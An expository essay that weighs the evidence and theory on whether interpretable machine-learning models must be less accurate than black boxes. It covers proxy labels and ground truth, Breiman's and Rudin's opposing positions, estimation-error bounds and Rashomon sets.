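# Accuracy and interpretability in machine learning: whether one must be traded for the other, and why ground truth matters

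## What accuracy, interpretability and ground truth mean

Machine learning is a way of building predictive formulas from examples. For example, a bank has records of past loans that show which borrowers repaid. A learning method searches those records for a formula, called a model, that links the details of a loan to its outcome. The bank then applies the model to new applicants. Some models are short enough to fit on an index card, but others contain millions of numbers and reach their answers in ways nobody can follow.

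Researchers disagree about whether a model must be less accurate to be interpretable. Many hold that the most accurate models have to be opaque, so choosing a model people can understand means accepting worse predictions. Others call that a myth. A third group objects that accuracy only measures agreement with a set of recorded answers, and that the dispute can't be settled until people agree that those answers are right. Much of the disagreement comes from vague terms, of which "trade-off" is probably the vaguest.

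### Scoring predictions

Most of the models in dispute come from supervised learning. The method takes a set of inputs, each paired with a recorded answer called its label, and produces a model that predicts the answer for new inputs. The inputs may be tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, with each column having its own meaning (age, income, number of late payments). Or they may be raw material such as images and text, where a single pixel or word carries little information by itself.

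A model could score perfectly on the examples it was fitted to by memorising them, so developers fit it on training data and score it on separate test data. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) includes this separation in its definition of test data. Predictive accuracy, in the broad sense, is any measure of how well a model's predictions match the reference answers for these unseen cases.

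Take a problem from Google's *Datasets*, a page of the company's machine-learning course. A firm wants to send helmet coupons to people who own bicycles. Its records have no column for ownership, but they do have one for recent bicycle purchases, and the firm uses that as the label. Six invented customers make up the test data:

| Customer | Model's score | Prediction (cut-off 0.5) | Label: bought a bicycle? | Result |
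|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | yes | yes | right |
| B | 0.80 | yes | no | wrong |
| C | 0.65 | yes | yes | right |
| D | 0.40 | no | yes | wrong |
| E | 0.30 | no | no | right |
| F | 0.10 | no | no | right |

Two of the six predictions are wrong, an error rate of 33%. That figure depends on the cut-off as well as the model. Moving the cut-off to 0.35 corrects the prediction for D and reduces the error rate to 17%, although no score has changed.

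The AUC, or area under the curve, does not depend on a cut-off. Google's *Classification* defines it as the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Three buyers and three non-buyers make nine pairs. The model ranks seven of them correctly, but it places B, who bought nothing, above C and D, who both bought something. The AUC is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC also depends on who is in the test set. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites an example from fertility medicine in which a large number of obvious cases had inflated the reported AUC.

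### What the label stands for

But the firm wants to know who owns a bicycle, not who bought one. Ownership is the target, the thing the firm wants to predict. The purchase record is a proxy label, which measures something related to the target but different from it. Purchases and ownership can differ because people buy bicycles as gifts. Suppose B received a bicycle for a birthday, and D bought one for a nephew but doesn't own one. The model then makes no mistakes when scored against ownership.

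A rival model could give the same scores but with those of B and D swapped. Measured against the purchase records, the rival is perfect and the original is wrong a third of the time. The results are reversed when the models are measured against ownership. The database contains only the purchase records, so a test using it would favor the rival.

Ground truth means the answers that people treat as correct when they train or score a model. In a note to its definition, ISO/IEC warns that ground truth need not match the real-world value. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y* for the target, which nobody observes, and Y for the proxy that the model learns to predict. Their examples pair medical need with the cost of care, recidivism with re-arrest, and creditworthiness with loan default. People disagree about how badly such gaps damage comparisons between models.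 Some tasks have no gap, such as judging whether X has won a finished game of tic-tac-toe, because the board shows the answer.

### What makes a model interpretable

Interpretability has no equivalent of the test set used to measure accuracy. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They scored the methods on their predictions because they saw no consistent and objective way to compare interpretability across different kinds of model.

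Most of the argument relies on a definition from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or obeys what people know about the domain. For instance, a lender might require that predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise. The right constraint depends on the kind of data. For tables it usually includes sparsity, the use of few variables, but Rudin and colleagues doubt that anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. The opposite of an interpretable model is a black box, which is either too complicated for people to follow or kept secret by its owner.

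A rule list is one such constrained form. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, derived this one from the passenger records of the *Titanic*. The reader goes down it and stops at the first line that fits:

| Passenger | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Adult man | 21% |
| Otherwise, third class | 44% |
| Otherwise, first class | 96% |
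| Anyone else | 88% |

A scoring system allows only a few whole-number points, which the user adds up. Doctors use one named CHADS2 to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke, mini-stroke or clot | 2 |

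A 78-year-old with diabetes and nothing else on the list scores 2.

A generalized additive model is looser. It has the form

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(weight) + …

where b is a constant and each f is a curve that the method learns from the data. Anyone can plot the curve for age and read off what being 80 rather than 40 adds to the score. The form rules out an effect of age that depends on blood pressure, unless the builder puts in a separate term for that pair.

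Complicated black boxes don't have these limits. A boosted ensemble combines many decision trees, which are flow charts of simple questions. The method fits one small tree, fits a second to the first one's errors, then a third to the errors that remain, and so on, and adds up their outputs. A person can read any one of the trees, but it typically takes hundreds or thousands of them to rival the accuracy of other methods, as the computer scientist Zachary Lipton pointed out in KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability*. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. After a few layers, the inputs are so thoroughly mixed that a single weight rarely stands for anything a person could name.

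Letham and colleagues compared some of these forms on stroke prediction, using the insurance claims of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, 14% of whom had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. They divided the patients into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. The average AUC was 0.721 for CHADS2, 0.756 for a seven-line rule list, and 0.774 for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees.

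So what did readability cost? Against the rule list, 0.018, somewhat more than the standard deviation of either figure across the five rounds. Against CHADS2, which people designed by hand from far fewer data, the cost looks three times as large. The choice of which interpretable model to enter in the race matters a good deal. (The labels here are strokes as insurance claims record them, so a stroke that never reached a claim would count as no stroke.)

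### Transparency and explanation after the fact

Error rate and AUC need only predictions and ground truth. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) infers that people who also ask for interpretability want something those scores leave out. The later magazine version gives the example of a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier may learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it will do very well on test photographs from the same set.

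Lipton then distinguishes two senses of interpretability. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post-hoc explanation is information that a separate method extracts from a trained model, such as a highlighted region of an image, a few similar past cases, or a sentence of reasons.

Transparency has several definitions. Under the strictest, a model is transparent if a person can take the inputs and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. A weaker definition requires only that each part of the model mean something. A third requires that people understand the training procedure, for example by proving that it always arrives at the same solution. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, easily meets the third definition but fails the strictest once it has thousands of inputs. Its weights can also mislead. For example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative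 depending on whether the model also includes old age.

The supposed loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model depends on which models count as interpretable. In the stroke study, a logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) with a penalty that discourages large weights scored 0.767. Letham and colleagues did not count it as interpretable. If they had, the gap between it and the random forest would be 0.007.

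Post-hoc explanations leave a model's predictions unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy. If they count as interpretability, the trade-off disappears by definition. *Improving Explanations* (2026) acknowledges that they preserve accuracy but cautions that some are less faithful to the model because they work through a simpler stand-in. Rudin rejects them for high-stakes decisions because an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and one that always agreed could replace the black box. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, think this is too harsh, since some methods that use a network's internals have passed fidelity checks. On either view, the question of whether interpretability reduces accuracy matters only for transparency.

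### Three claims under one name

People who assert or deny "the trade-off" may have any of three claims in mind, and evidence against one can leave the others standing.

The *universal claim* is that interpretability lowers accuracy on every problem. A single problem on which an interpretable model does as well as the best black box refutes it. Letham and colleagues trained several methods to tell from the final board of a tic-tac-toe game whether X had won. Their rule list contained the eight ways to get three in a row and was right every time, while two black boxes, a random forest and a support vector machine, each scored 99%. Tic-tac-toe is a toy problem that suits rules perfectly, but it is still a counterexample to the universal claim.

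Few people claim that interpretability always reduces accuracy, though some come close. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes a "fundamental" loss of expressivity, the range of patterns a model can represent, in interpretable models. A narrower range reduces accuracy only when the pattern in the data falls outside it. The paper also recommends using the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough, which assumes that such a model sometimes exists.

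The *typical-case claim* is that interpretability usually reduces accuracy. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, states that the two "generally tend to trend in opposite directions". Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at the firm Fair Isaac, found that interpretable models there did at least as well as black boxes, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). His finding is another counterexample to the universal claim, but it is only weak evidence against the typical-case claim, which allows exceptions.

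To refute the typical-case claim, someone has to survey many problems chosen without regard to the result, tune both kinds of model with equal care, and find that the accuracy gap is usually zero or too small to matter. Rudin fairly questions judging interpretable models by comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. The result will also depend on which problems the survey includes. Rudin and colleagues see no scientific evidence of a general trade-off, and say that most methods predict about equally well on tabular data. They grant that neural networks have the advantage on raw data such as images, where they argue for networks with interpretable parts. A trade-off could therefore be typical for images but not for tabular data.

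According to the *limited-time claim*, a team with a given deadline, skills and tools will get either a more accurate model or a more interpretable one. Crook and colleagues propose a version of this for some real-world tasks, and add that more time may allow the team to improve both accuracy and interpretability. Comparisons of finished models cannot refute the claim, because they leave out the time and resources each model took to build. Refuting it would require matched teams working to the same deadline, and an interpretable model that is at least as accurate as the other.

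Rudin concedes that interpretability constraints make a model harder to fit and that someone with domain knowledge has to choose them, but argues that high stakes justify the extra work. Crook and colleagues agree about the stakes, but want both approaches to get the same resources, since a team could also spend the extra months studying how a black-box model works.

Computing time is the easiest part of the effort to measure, and an interpretable model can need more or less of it than other models do. Billa and colleagues found that methods which explicitly optimise for sparse models take significantly longer to train. In the stroke study, the rule list took 21 minutes to train, compared with three seconds for the logistic regression and more than eleven hours for the random forest. Better software can greatly reduce training time. Rudin estimates that checking every possible rule list for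 a fairly small dataset might take a laptop until the end of the universe, but reports that the program CORELS found the best one for a set of Florida arrest records in under a minute.

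## The case that interpretability costs accuracy

Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, made the classic case for a trade-off. He had spent thirteen years as a consultant, predicting things like ozone levels, before he joined Berkeley's statistics department in 1980 and found that almost every journal article began by assuming that a particular formula had generated the data. Statisticians in this "data modeling" culture fit the formula and draw conclusions from its weights. Breiman belonged to a smaller culture, about 2% of the profession by his estimate, that treats the process behind the data as unknown and judges a method by how well it predicts unseen cases.

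His complaint about the majority is also an argument about interpretability. The weights in a regression describe the regression, so if it imitates nature poorly, someone can understand it perfectly and still learn little about nature.

### Trees, forests and hepatitis

Breiman gave single decision trees a B for prediction and an A+ for interpretability. When he showed one to a group of Colorado judges as part of a study of court delays, he overheard a judge say he had always known one district was dragging its feet. Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow the votes of a hundred trees.

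He compared the two on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors on all of them. These are five of the ten:

| Data set | Error, single tree | Error, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Results like these led him to what he called the Occam dilemma: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." The gap varies, though, from about 1 point for diabetes to 11 for digits. The table also includes only one interpretable method, CART, the tree-growing method that Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984.

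His medical example compares a random forest with logistic regression, which doctors use widely. The data cover 19 variables for each of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression reduced it to 17.4% and the random forest to 12.3%. Both figures are averages over 100 runs, each holding back a random tenth of the patients for testing.

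Breiman then looked at what a doctor would learn from each model. The regression's largest standardised weights were on variables 7 and 11, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, which is worse than assuming that everyone lives. For the forest, he shuffled one variable's values at a time among the held-out patients and measured how much the error rose. It rose most for variables 12 and 17, and a forest given either of them alone was wrong only 14.3% of the time. So he learned more about hepatitis from the black box, with a post-hoc explanation, than from the readable model. He concluded, "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," and advised getting the accuracy first and then trying to understand where it comes from.

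In the same example, logistic regression on variable 12 alone, which is about as simple as a model can be, had an error rate of 15.7%, lower than the regression on all 19 variables. That reduces the forest's lead from 5.1 points to 3.4, or from about eight patients in 155 to five. Breiman tried variable 12 because it stood out in the forest's results on the same 155 patients, so the 15.7% is probably a little too low. Still, part of the accuracy gap that seemed to come from interpretability came from a badly chosen regression, which weakens the dilemma.

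### Why medicine might accept the exchange

Breiman's biostatistician friends told him that doctors would choose the model they could interpret. According to Fazelpour's *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the philosopher Alex London argued against that choice in 2019, on the grounds that accurate and reliable decisions matter more in health care than understanding how a model reaches them.

The argument starts from how little medicine can explain. Structural engineers can say why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the forces involved, but doctors seldom know that much about the body. They prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium, used for more than half a century, steadies patients' moods. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed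 that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false.

London reasons that if explanations are this unreliable, tests of whether a treatment or a model works protect patients better. A less accurate model misses more diagnoses and sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests. Doctors may also mistake the associations in a readable model for causes and act on them. London says developers should still validate even a high-scoring black box for one specific task, test it against standard care in prospective trials, and keep checking it once it is in use.

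This argument is about what to do when the more accurate model is the opaque one. It is not evidence that this happens often, and when an interpretable model predicts equally well, London's concern for patients is not a reason to avoid it.

### Interpretable models as a subset

Breiman's evidence comes from particular data sets. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, looked for conclusions that hold for any data and any notion of interpretability. They model the act of requiring interpretability without defining the term.

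Let H be the model class, the set of all models that a learning method may choose from. Someone judges each model in H to be interpretable or not, without looking at the training data. The models that pass form a smaller set, H_I. If H contains decision trees, for example, H_I might be the trees with no more than five splits. Write R(h) for the probability that model h misclassifies a new case. Then

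min R(h) over all h in H ≤ min R(h) over all h in H_I

The best interpretable model is a member of H, so the best model in H can't be worse. Likewise, the tallest pupil in a school can't be shorter than the tallest pupil in one of its classes.

The inequality matters most when H is very rich. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* points out that neural networks can approximate very large classes of functions, so a wide enough network can capture most patterns. But the inequality only applies when one set contains the other. A logistic regression is not a kind of random forest, so the inequality does not imply that the best forest beats the best regression, only that the best model chosen from both sets does at least as well as the best regression.

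"At best" is an important qualification, because nobody gets to see R(h). A learning method sees a training sample S and typically picks the model with the fewest errors on it. Call that model A(S), and write R*(H) for the lowest error of any model in H. The error of the chosen model then splits in two:

R(A(S)) = R*(H) + [R(A(S)) − R*(H)]

R*(H) is the approximation error. It depends on the model class, not the sample, and it includes mistakes no model could avoid, as when two patients have identical records and only one dies. The term in brackets is the estimation error, the extra error from choosing a model using limited data.

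Restricting the choice to interpretable models can only raise the approximation error or leave it unchanged, but it tends to lower the estimation error. Each model in a class has some gap between its error on the sample and its true error. The chosen model can look better on the sample than it is by at most the largest such gap, and the truly best model can look worse by at most the same amount. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore bound the estimation error by twice the largest gap, and the largest gap in a subset cannot exceed the largest in the full class.

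Suppose the approximation error is 10% for H and 12% for the interpretable class H_I. If the estimation errors are 5% and 2%, the interpretable model has the lower total error, 14% against 15%. With enough data, both estimation errors become negligible, and the interpretable model's total error is higher, 12% against 10%. The mathematical case for a trade-off is therefore strongest when data are plentiful and the interpretable models miss part of the real pattern.

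Requiring interpretability can also make learning computationally harder, even when it doesn't increase approximation error. For example, rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold, are fairly easy to read. But even when one of these rules fits the data perfectly, no method can reliably find a good rule of this form in a reasonable time unless RP = NP, an equality in complexity theory that is widely doubted.

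A learner can avoid the difficulty of finding the short rule by giving up the readable form. A rule of the form "A or B or C" is logically equivalent to a long list of three-way alternatives, "u or v or w", all of which must hold. With 20 yes-or-no variables there are 40 possible conditions, since each variable may be true or false, and so 40³ = 64,000 such alternatives. The learner starts with all of them and crosses out any that fails for a known positive case. This is quick, although the guarantee on its accuracy requires more data. The resulting rule may classify every case exactly as the short one does, but it can contain thousands of alternatives, which nobody would want to read.

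### The price of interpretability

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, express the accuracy gap between simpler and more complex models as a curve. For each permitted level of complexity, they look for the model with the lowest error, and the curve shows how much error each simplification adds. They measure complexity in steps that a reader could understand one at a time, such as setting one weight in a linear model or adding one split to a tree.

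Their simplest case estimates a child's age from height and weight, both standardised. The best linear formula is

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

and the errors are as follows:

| Variables in the model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.04 |
| Height | 0.42 |
| Height and weight | 0.25 |

Leaving out weight increases the error by 0.17, but it shortens the formula and removes a term that is misleading on its own. Heavier children are generally older, yet weight has a negative sign in the full model because height and weight are closely correlated and the weight term corrects the prediction from height. A reader who started with the weight term alone would have an error of 4.74, more than twice the error with no model. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore prefer a measure that also counts the errors of the partial models a reader goes through to reach the full one.

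In predicting average test scores in California schools, almost no accuracy is lost. A linear model with four variables has an error of 0.097, compared with 0.095 for the best linear model. However, both examples compare linear models only with other linear models, and measure error on the data used to fit them. They show how to calculate the accuracy lost, but not how much a black box would have gained on new cases.

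*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* does make that comparison.

This 2026 paper studies kidneys from deceased donors and uses XGBoost, a boosted ensemble, as its black box. The interpretable system certifies a decision through a single tree, a sparse forest, or both. When both certified the decision, the rules added essentially no cost relative to XGBoost. When only one did, the average decision cost was 20% to 28% higher. Those kidneys made up 14.2% of the test set but accounted for about two-thirds of the additional cost. This supports the case for a trade-off, since a small average gap can hide a large one where a decision-maker most needs help.

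### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

People often accept a loss of accuracy because they expect a simple rule to be fairer. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proved that, under certain assumptions, a simple rule is also less fair than it could be.

In their model, an institution ranks applicants and admits them from the top down. Each applicant has a true value, f, which depends on their features, not their group. One group is disadvantaged, meaning that the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants rises with f. No two sets of applicants have the same average value by coincidence. A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, as a short decision tree does, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value. At least one cell must contain applicants with different values.

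The theorem is that every such rule is strictly improvable, meaning that some other rule does at least as well on both efficiency (the average value of those admitted) and equity (the share of them who are disadvantaged), however many places there are. For some number of places, the other rule does strictly better on both.

Their worked example has two features, which might be grades and essays at a college. With 1,000 applicants and suitable numbers, it looks like this:

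| Strong grades | Strong essay | True value | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 360 | 10 |
| Yes | No | just above 0 | 90 | 40 |
| No | Yes | slightly lower still | 40 | 90 |
| No | No | 0 | 10 | 360 |

Suppose the college looks only at grades and fills its 100 places at random from the 500 applicants with strong grades. The average value of the students it admits is about 0.74, and on average ten of them are disadvantaged. If it instead first admits the ten disadvantaged applicants who have both strong grades and strong essays, and fills the other 90 places as before, the average value rises to about 0.76 and the expected number of disadvantaged students to about 17.

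Ignoring essays also gives colleges a reason to consider group membership. Among applicants with strong grades, the advantaged have an average value of about 0.8 and the disadvantaged about 0.2, so a college that cares only about efficiency would gain by checking each applicant's group and ranking the disadvantaged lower. If it read the essays, it would have no reason to do this. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that any group-blind rule that combines applicants of different value creates this incentive.

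Their result is less damaging to interpretable models than it may seem. The improved rule in the example treats applicants differently according to their group, which the law sometimes forbids. With 370 places, ranking by true value admits only ten disadvantaged applicants, compared with about 37 under the grades-only rule, so greater accuracy alone would not have produced the improvement. The theorem also assumes that f is known, so there is no estimation error and no proxy label. It concerns the pooling of different people, which is only one way to make a model interpretable. A more general version covers any group-blind model that pools applicants and scores them at their average, including one too complicated to read. An additive model that gives each applicant a separate score pools nobody, so the theorem does not apply to it.

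### What the inequality leaves open

The central inequality uses "≤", so its two sides can be equal. They are equal whenever one of the best models in the whole class is interpretable, as with the rule list for tic-tac-toe. Fazelpour derives the same inequality and concludes that interpretability reduces accuracy only if no interpretable model is among the accurate ones. He argues that it is a mistake to assume such a loss in advance.

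In *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz write that they are "not aware of any actual proof" that the trade-off exists. They contrast it with fairness, where an impossibility theorem shows that some statistical measures conflict. They think a similar theorem for interpretability would be hard to state because interpretability depends on the context, whereas accuracy has a precise definition. They also list Dziugaite and colleagues among those who take the trade-off for granted. That seems unfair, because Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible, including one in which restricting the choice to interpretable models improves accuracy.

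Newer theorems come closer to a proof. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) establishes a trade-off among the complexity of the environment, the performance of the AI, and the complete faithfulness and interpretability of an explanation. The trade-off depends on the environment's complexity, and the theorem does not show whether a particular table of patient records is complex enough for the limit to matter.

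*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further and argues that the valuable capabilities of large language models are exactly the ones nobody can explain. It cites an earlier "Complexity Gap Theorem", by which any explanation much simpler than a model must disagree with that model on some inputs. The theorem concerns agreement with the model, not with the ground truth, so if the model is wrong on those inputs, a simpler model that disagrees with it may be right.

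Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, rejects the trade-off even for language models and calls it an artefact of how people design the models. He reports interpretable language models that perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. This result is compatible with the inequality, which allows equal performance.

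## The case that no trade-off is necessary

Since the inequality allows a tie, anyone who denies the trade-off has to show that ties, or near-ties, are common. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict, and her main claim is that near-ties are common in one large class of problems, those with tabular data. Once someone has prepared the columns properly, she says, there is often no significant difference in performance between complicated methods (deep networks, boosted trees, random forests) and much simpler ones (logistic regression, rule lists).

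Rudin draws on published comparisons and her own experience. She reports that tuning a single method can change the score more than switching to another one. She thinks published gaps between methods are exaggerated because reviewers often reject papers that show small gains, which gives researchers a reason to choose favourable datasets and tune the rival methods badly. That is plausible, but researchers who publish an interpretable method have a similar reason to report that it loses no accuracy. She also says that in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance she has not found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, though she allows that one may exist. She and her collaborators chose those problems, so they are not a random sample.

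### The DARPA chart and the 1984 tree

Rudin reproduces a chart from a 2016 funding announcement by DARPA, the US military's research agency, as an example of blind belief in the trade-off. The chart shows the performance of learning methods falling smoothly as they become more explainable. It is not based on measurements. Its axes have no units, and it is unclear which algorithms, on which data, would produce such a picture. Rudin also points out that anyone can manufacture a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it predicts badly, which is not how an analyst would build a simple one. These objections rule out the chart as evidence of a trade-off without showing that none exists.

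Rudin's complaint about comparing old methods with new ones has a technical basis. CART, a 1984 method for growing decision trees, adds one test at a time. It picks the test that best separates the cases at that point and never checks whether another combination would have worked better. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds. Testing either condition alone can leave the cases as evenly mixed as before, so CART has no basis for choosing it, although a tree that tests both is always right. Rudin writes that methods of this kind might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

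*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* criticizes Breiman for judging all decision trees by CART, but acknowledges that the computers of his day could hardly have found better ones. Newer programs find accurate small trees within minutes, even for large datasets, and some can list every good one. Breiman's other simple models were linear. A linear score has to change by the same amount for every extra year of age, so it cannot match the risk of reoffending, which falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can follow that curve.

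Experiments would be needed to show how much of the gap in Breiman's comparisons came from his choice of simple methods. Better search programs exist, but they might not have closed the 11-point gap on handwritten digits.

### Repairing the data in New York

Benchmarks keep the data fixed, but in practice an analyst fits a model, looks at the results, finds faults in the data, corrects them and fits the model again. If a readable model makes those faults easier to spot, interpretability improves accuracy over the whole project, even if it doesn't improve accuracy in any single round.

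Rudin came to this view through a project she joined in 2007 to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. *A Process for Predicting Manhole Events in Manhattan* (Rudin, 2010) describes the task as ranking the electrical grid's manholes and service boxes by their vulnerability to serious events. The messy data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, cable records going back to the late nineteenth century, and reports from a new inspection programme. On a fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and neither boosting nor support vector machines improved on logistic regression.

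Reworking the data helped more. The power engineers could follow the logistic regression, and their comments exposed errors in the dataset and false assumptions about how the records were created. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool that profiled each manhole for the experts to review. The team used their feedback to remove outliers and "falsely predictive features", which correlate with the outcome in the records but would not help predict it. A note that a dispatcher adds after a fire would be an example. The most accurate models the team found were sparse ones built on the reworked columns, and the rankings helped set repair priorities.

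The project is good evidence that with messy records the choice of algorithm may matter less than the state of the data, but it is weaker evidence that the repairs required an interpretable model. Rudin calls the gains from reworking the data significant but gives no figure to compare with the 1%, and no second team tried to repair the same records with a black box and post-hoc explanations. A black box can also reveal faults. Rudin mentions a neural network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, and concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed the problem. Once the data has been corrected, a black box can use it too.

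### Why a smaller class can win on limited data

None of this explains why logistic regression kept up with boosting on the fixed dataset. One possible reason is estimation error, which tends to be larger for a larger model class when data are limited. Dziugaite and colleagues bound it by twice the largest gap between any model's error on the sample and its true error. For a class H with a finite number of models, |H|, there is a standard formula for that gap. With probability at least 1 − d, no model in the class has a gap larger than

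√( (ln|H| + ln(2/d)) / 2m )

where m is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. The derivation is short. For one model fixed in advance, a result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of a gap larger than ε at no more than 2e^(−2mε²). The chance that at least one of |H| models has such a gap is at most |H| times as large. Setting that product equal to d and solving for ε gives the formula.

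Take a small class whose models are fixed by 20 yes-or-no choices, so that there are 2²⁰ of them (about a million), and a large class with 1,000 such choices. Let d be 0.05. Doubling the formula gives these limits on the estimation error:

| Training examples | 2²⁰ models | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 1.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.037 |

Now suppose that the small class misses part of the real pattern, so its best model is wrong on an extra 5% of cases. With a thousand examples, adding 0.05 to its column gives 0.24, against 1.18 for the large class, so the small class still has the better guarantee. With a million examples, the large class has the better guarantee, at 0.037 against 0.056. The two guarantees are equal at about 395,000 examples.

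These figures are upper bounds, not actual errors. A bound of 1.18 is uninformative, because no model can be wrong more than 100% of the time, and Dziugaite and colleagues stress that a learned model may do far better than the worst case. The actual errors could therefore cross at a very different sample size, or the large class could have the lower error from the start. The calculation shows how an interpretable model can be more accurate on a table of 1,000 patients, but it doesn't prove that it will be.

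The crossing point also depends heavily on noise. If some model in the large class is never wrong, and the learner picks a model with no mistakes on the training data, a tighter limit applies:

(ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / m

This guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. With 10,000 examples, the large class now has a guarantee of 0.07, compared with 0.11 for the small class, and the two are equal at about 5,300 examples instead of 395,000. Dziugaite and colleagues warn that this faster rate can outweigh the benefit of a smaller class. Simple models may therefore lose their statistical advantage quickly on problems without noise.

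### Many models that are nearly as good

Rudin's explanation for the near-ties builds on Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. He used it to argue against his opponents in statistics, because two statisticians could fit different formulas, see both pass the usual tests, and reach different conclusions about nature. Rudin concludes, more hopefully, that if many models are accurate, one of them is probably readable.

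Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, turned this into a formal argument. For a given class of models, the Rashomon set contains every model whose training error is within a margin θ of the lowest. If the best model is wrong on 20% of the training cases and θ is 0.01, every model that is wrong on at most 21% belongs to the set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

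Models can be represented as points, with models that make similar predictions close together. A large Rashomon set may contain an entire ball around some complicated model, such as a curve with many bends. If every complicated model also has a simpler one within the ball's radius, such as a curve with fewer bends that runs close to the original, then the ball contains a simple model. That model is accurate because everything in the ball is in the Rashomon set.

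A cruder calculation shows why the ratio matters. It assumes that a class contains 1,000 interpretable models, scattered through it at random. If the Rashomon ratio is 1%, the chance that none of the 1,000 is accurate is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the ratio is one in a million, the chance that at least one is accurate is only about 0.1%.

Computing the ratio is rarely practical for a large class of models, so Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest an easier check, which is to run several very different methods on the data. If they score about the same, a simpler accurate model may well exist. The manhole data would pass, since the methods' scores differed by only 1%. Semenova, Rudin and Parr hypothesized that many real datasets have large Rashomon sets. Breiman had already seen one such case in Hoadley's credit models and dismissed it as an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

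### What noise does

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, proposed that noisy labels might make large Rashomon sets normal for data about people. These labels are noisy because outcomes such as whether a patient falls ill next year depend partly on chance events that no record contains, and because clerks sometimes enter the wrong outcome. Published estimates of label noise in real datasets range from 8% to 38.5%.

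Their explanation starts with the variance that noisy labels add. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, its error rate measured against the new labels is 26% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26). With each mistake counted as 1 and each correct prediction as 0, the variance per case rises from 0.09 to 0.19. This makes the training score a less reliable guide to the true error. The main term in their bound on the difference between the two grows with the square root of the variance, so here it rises by nearly half.

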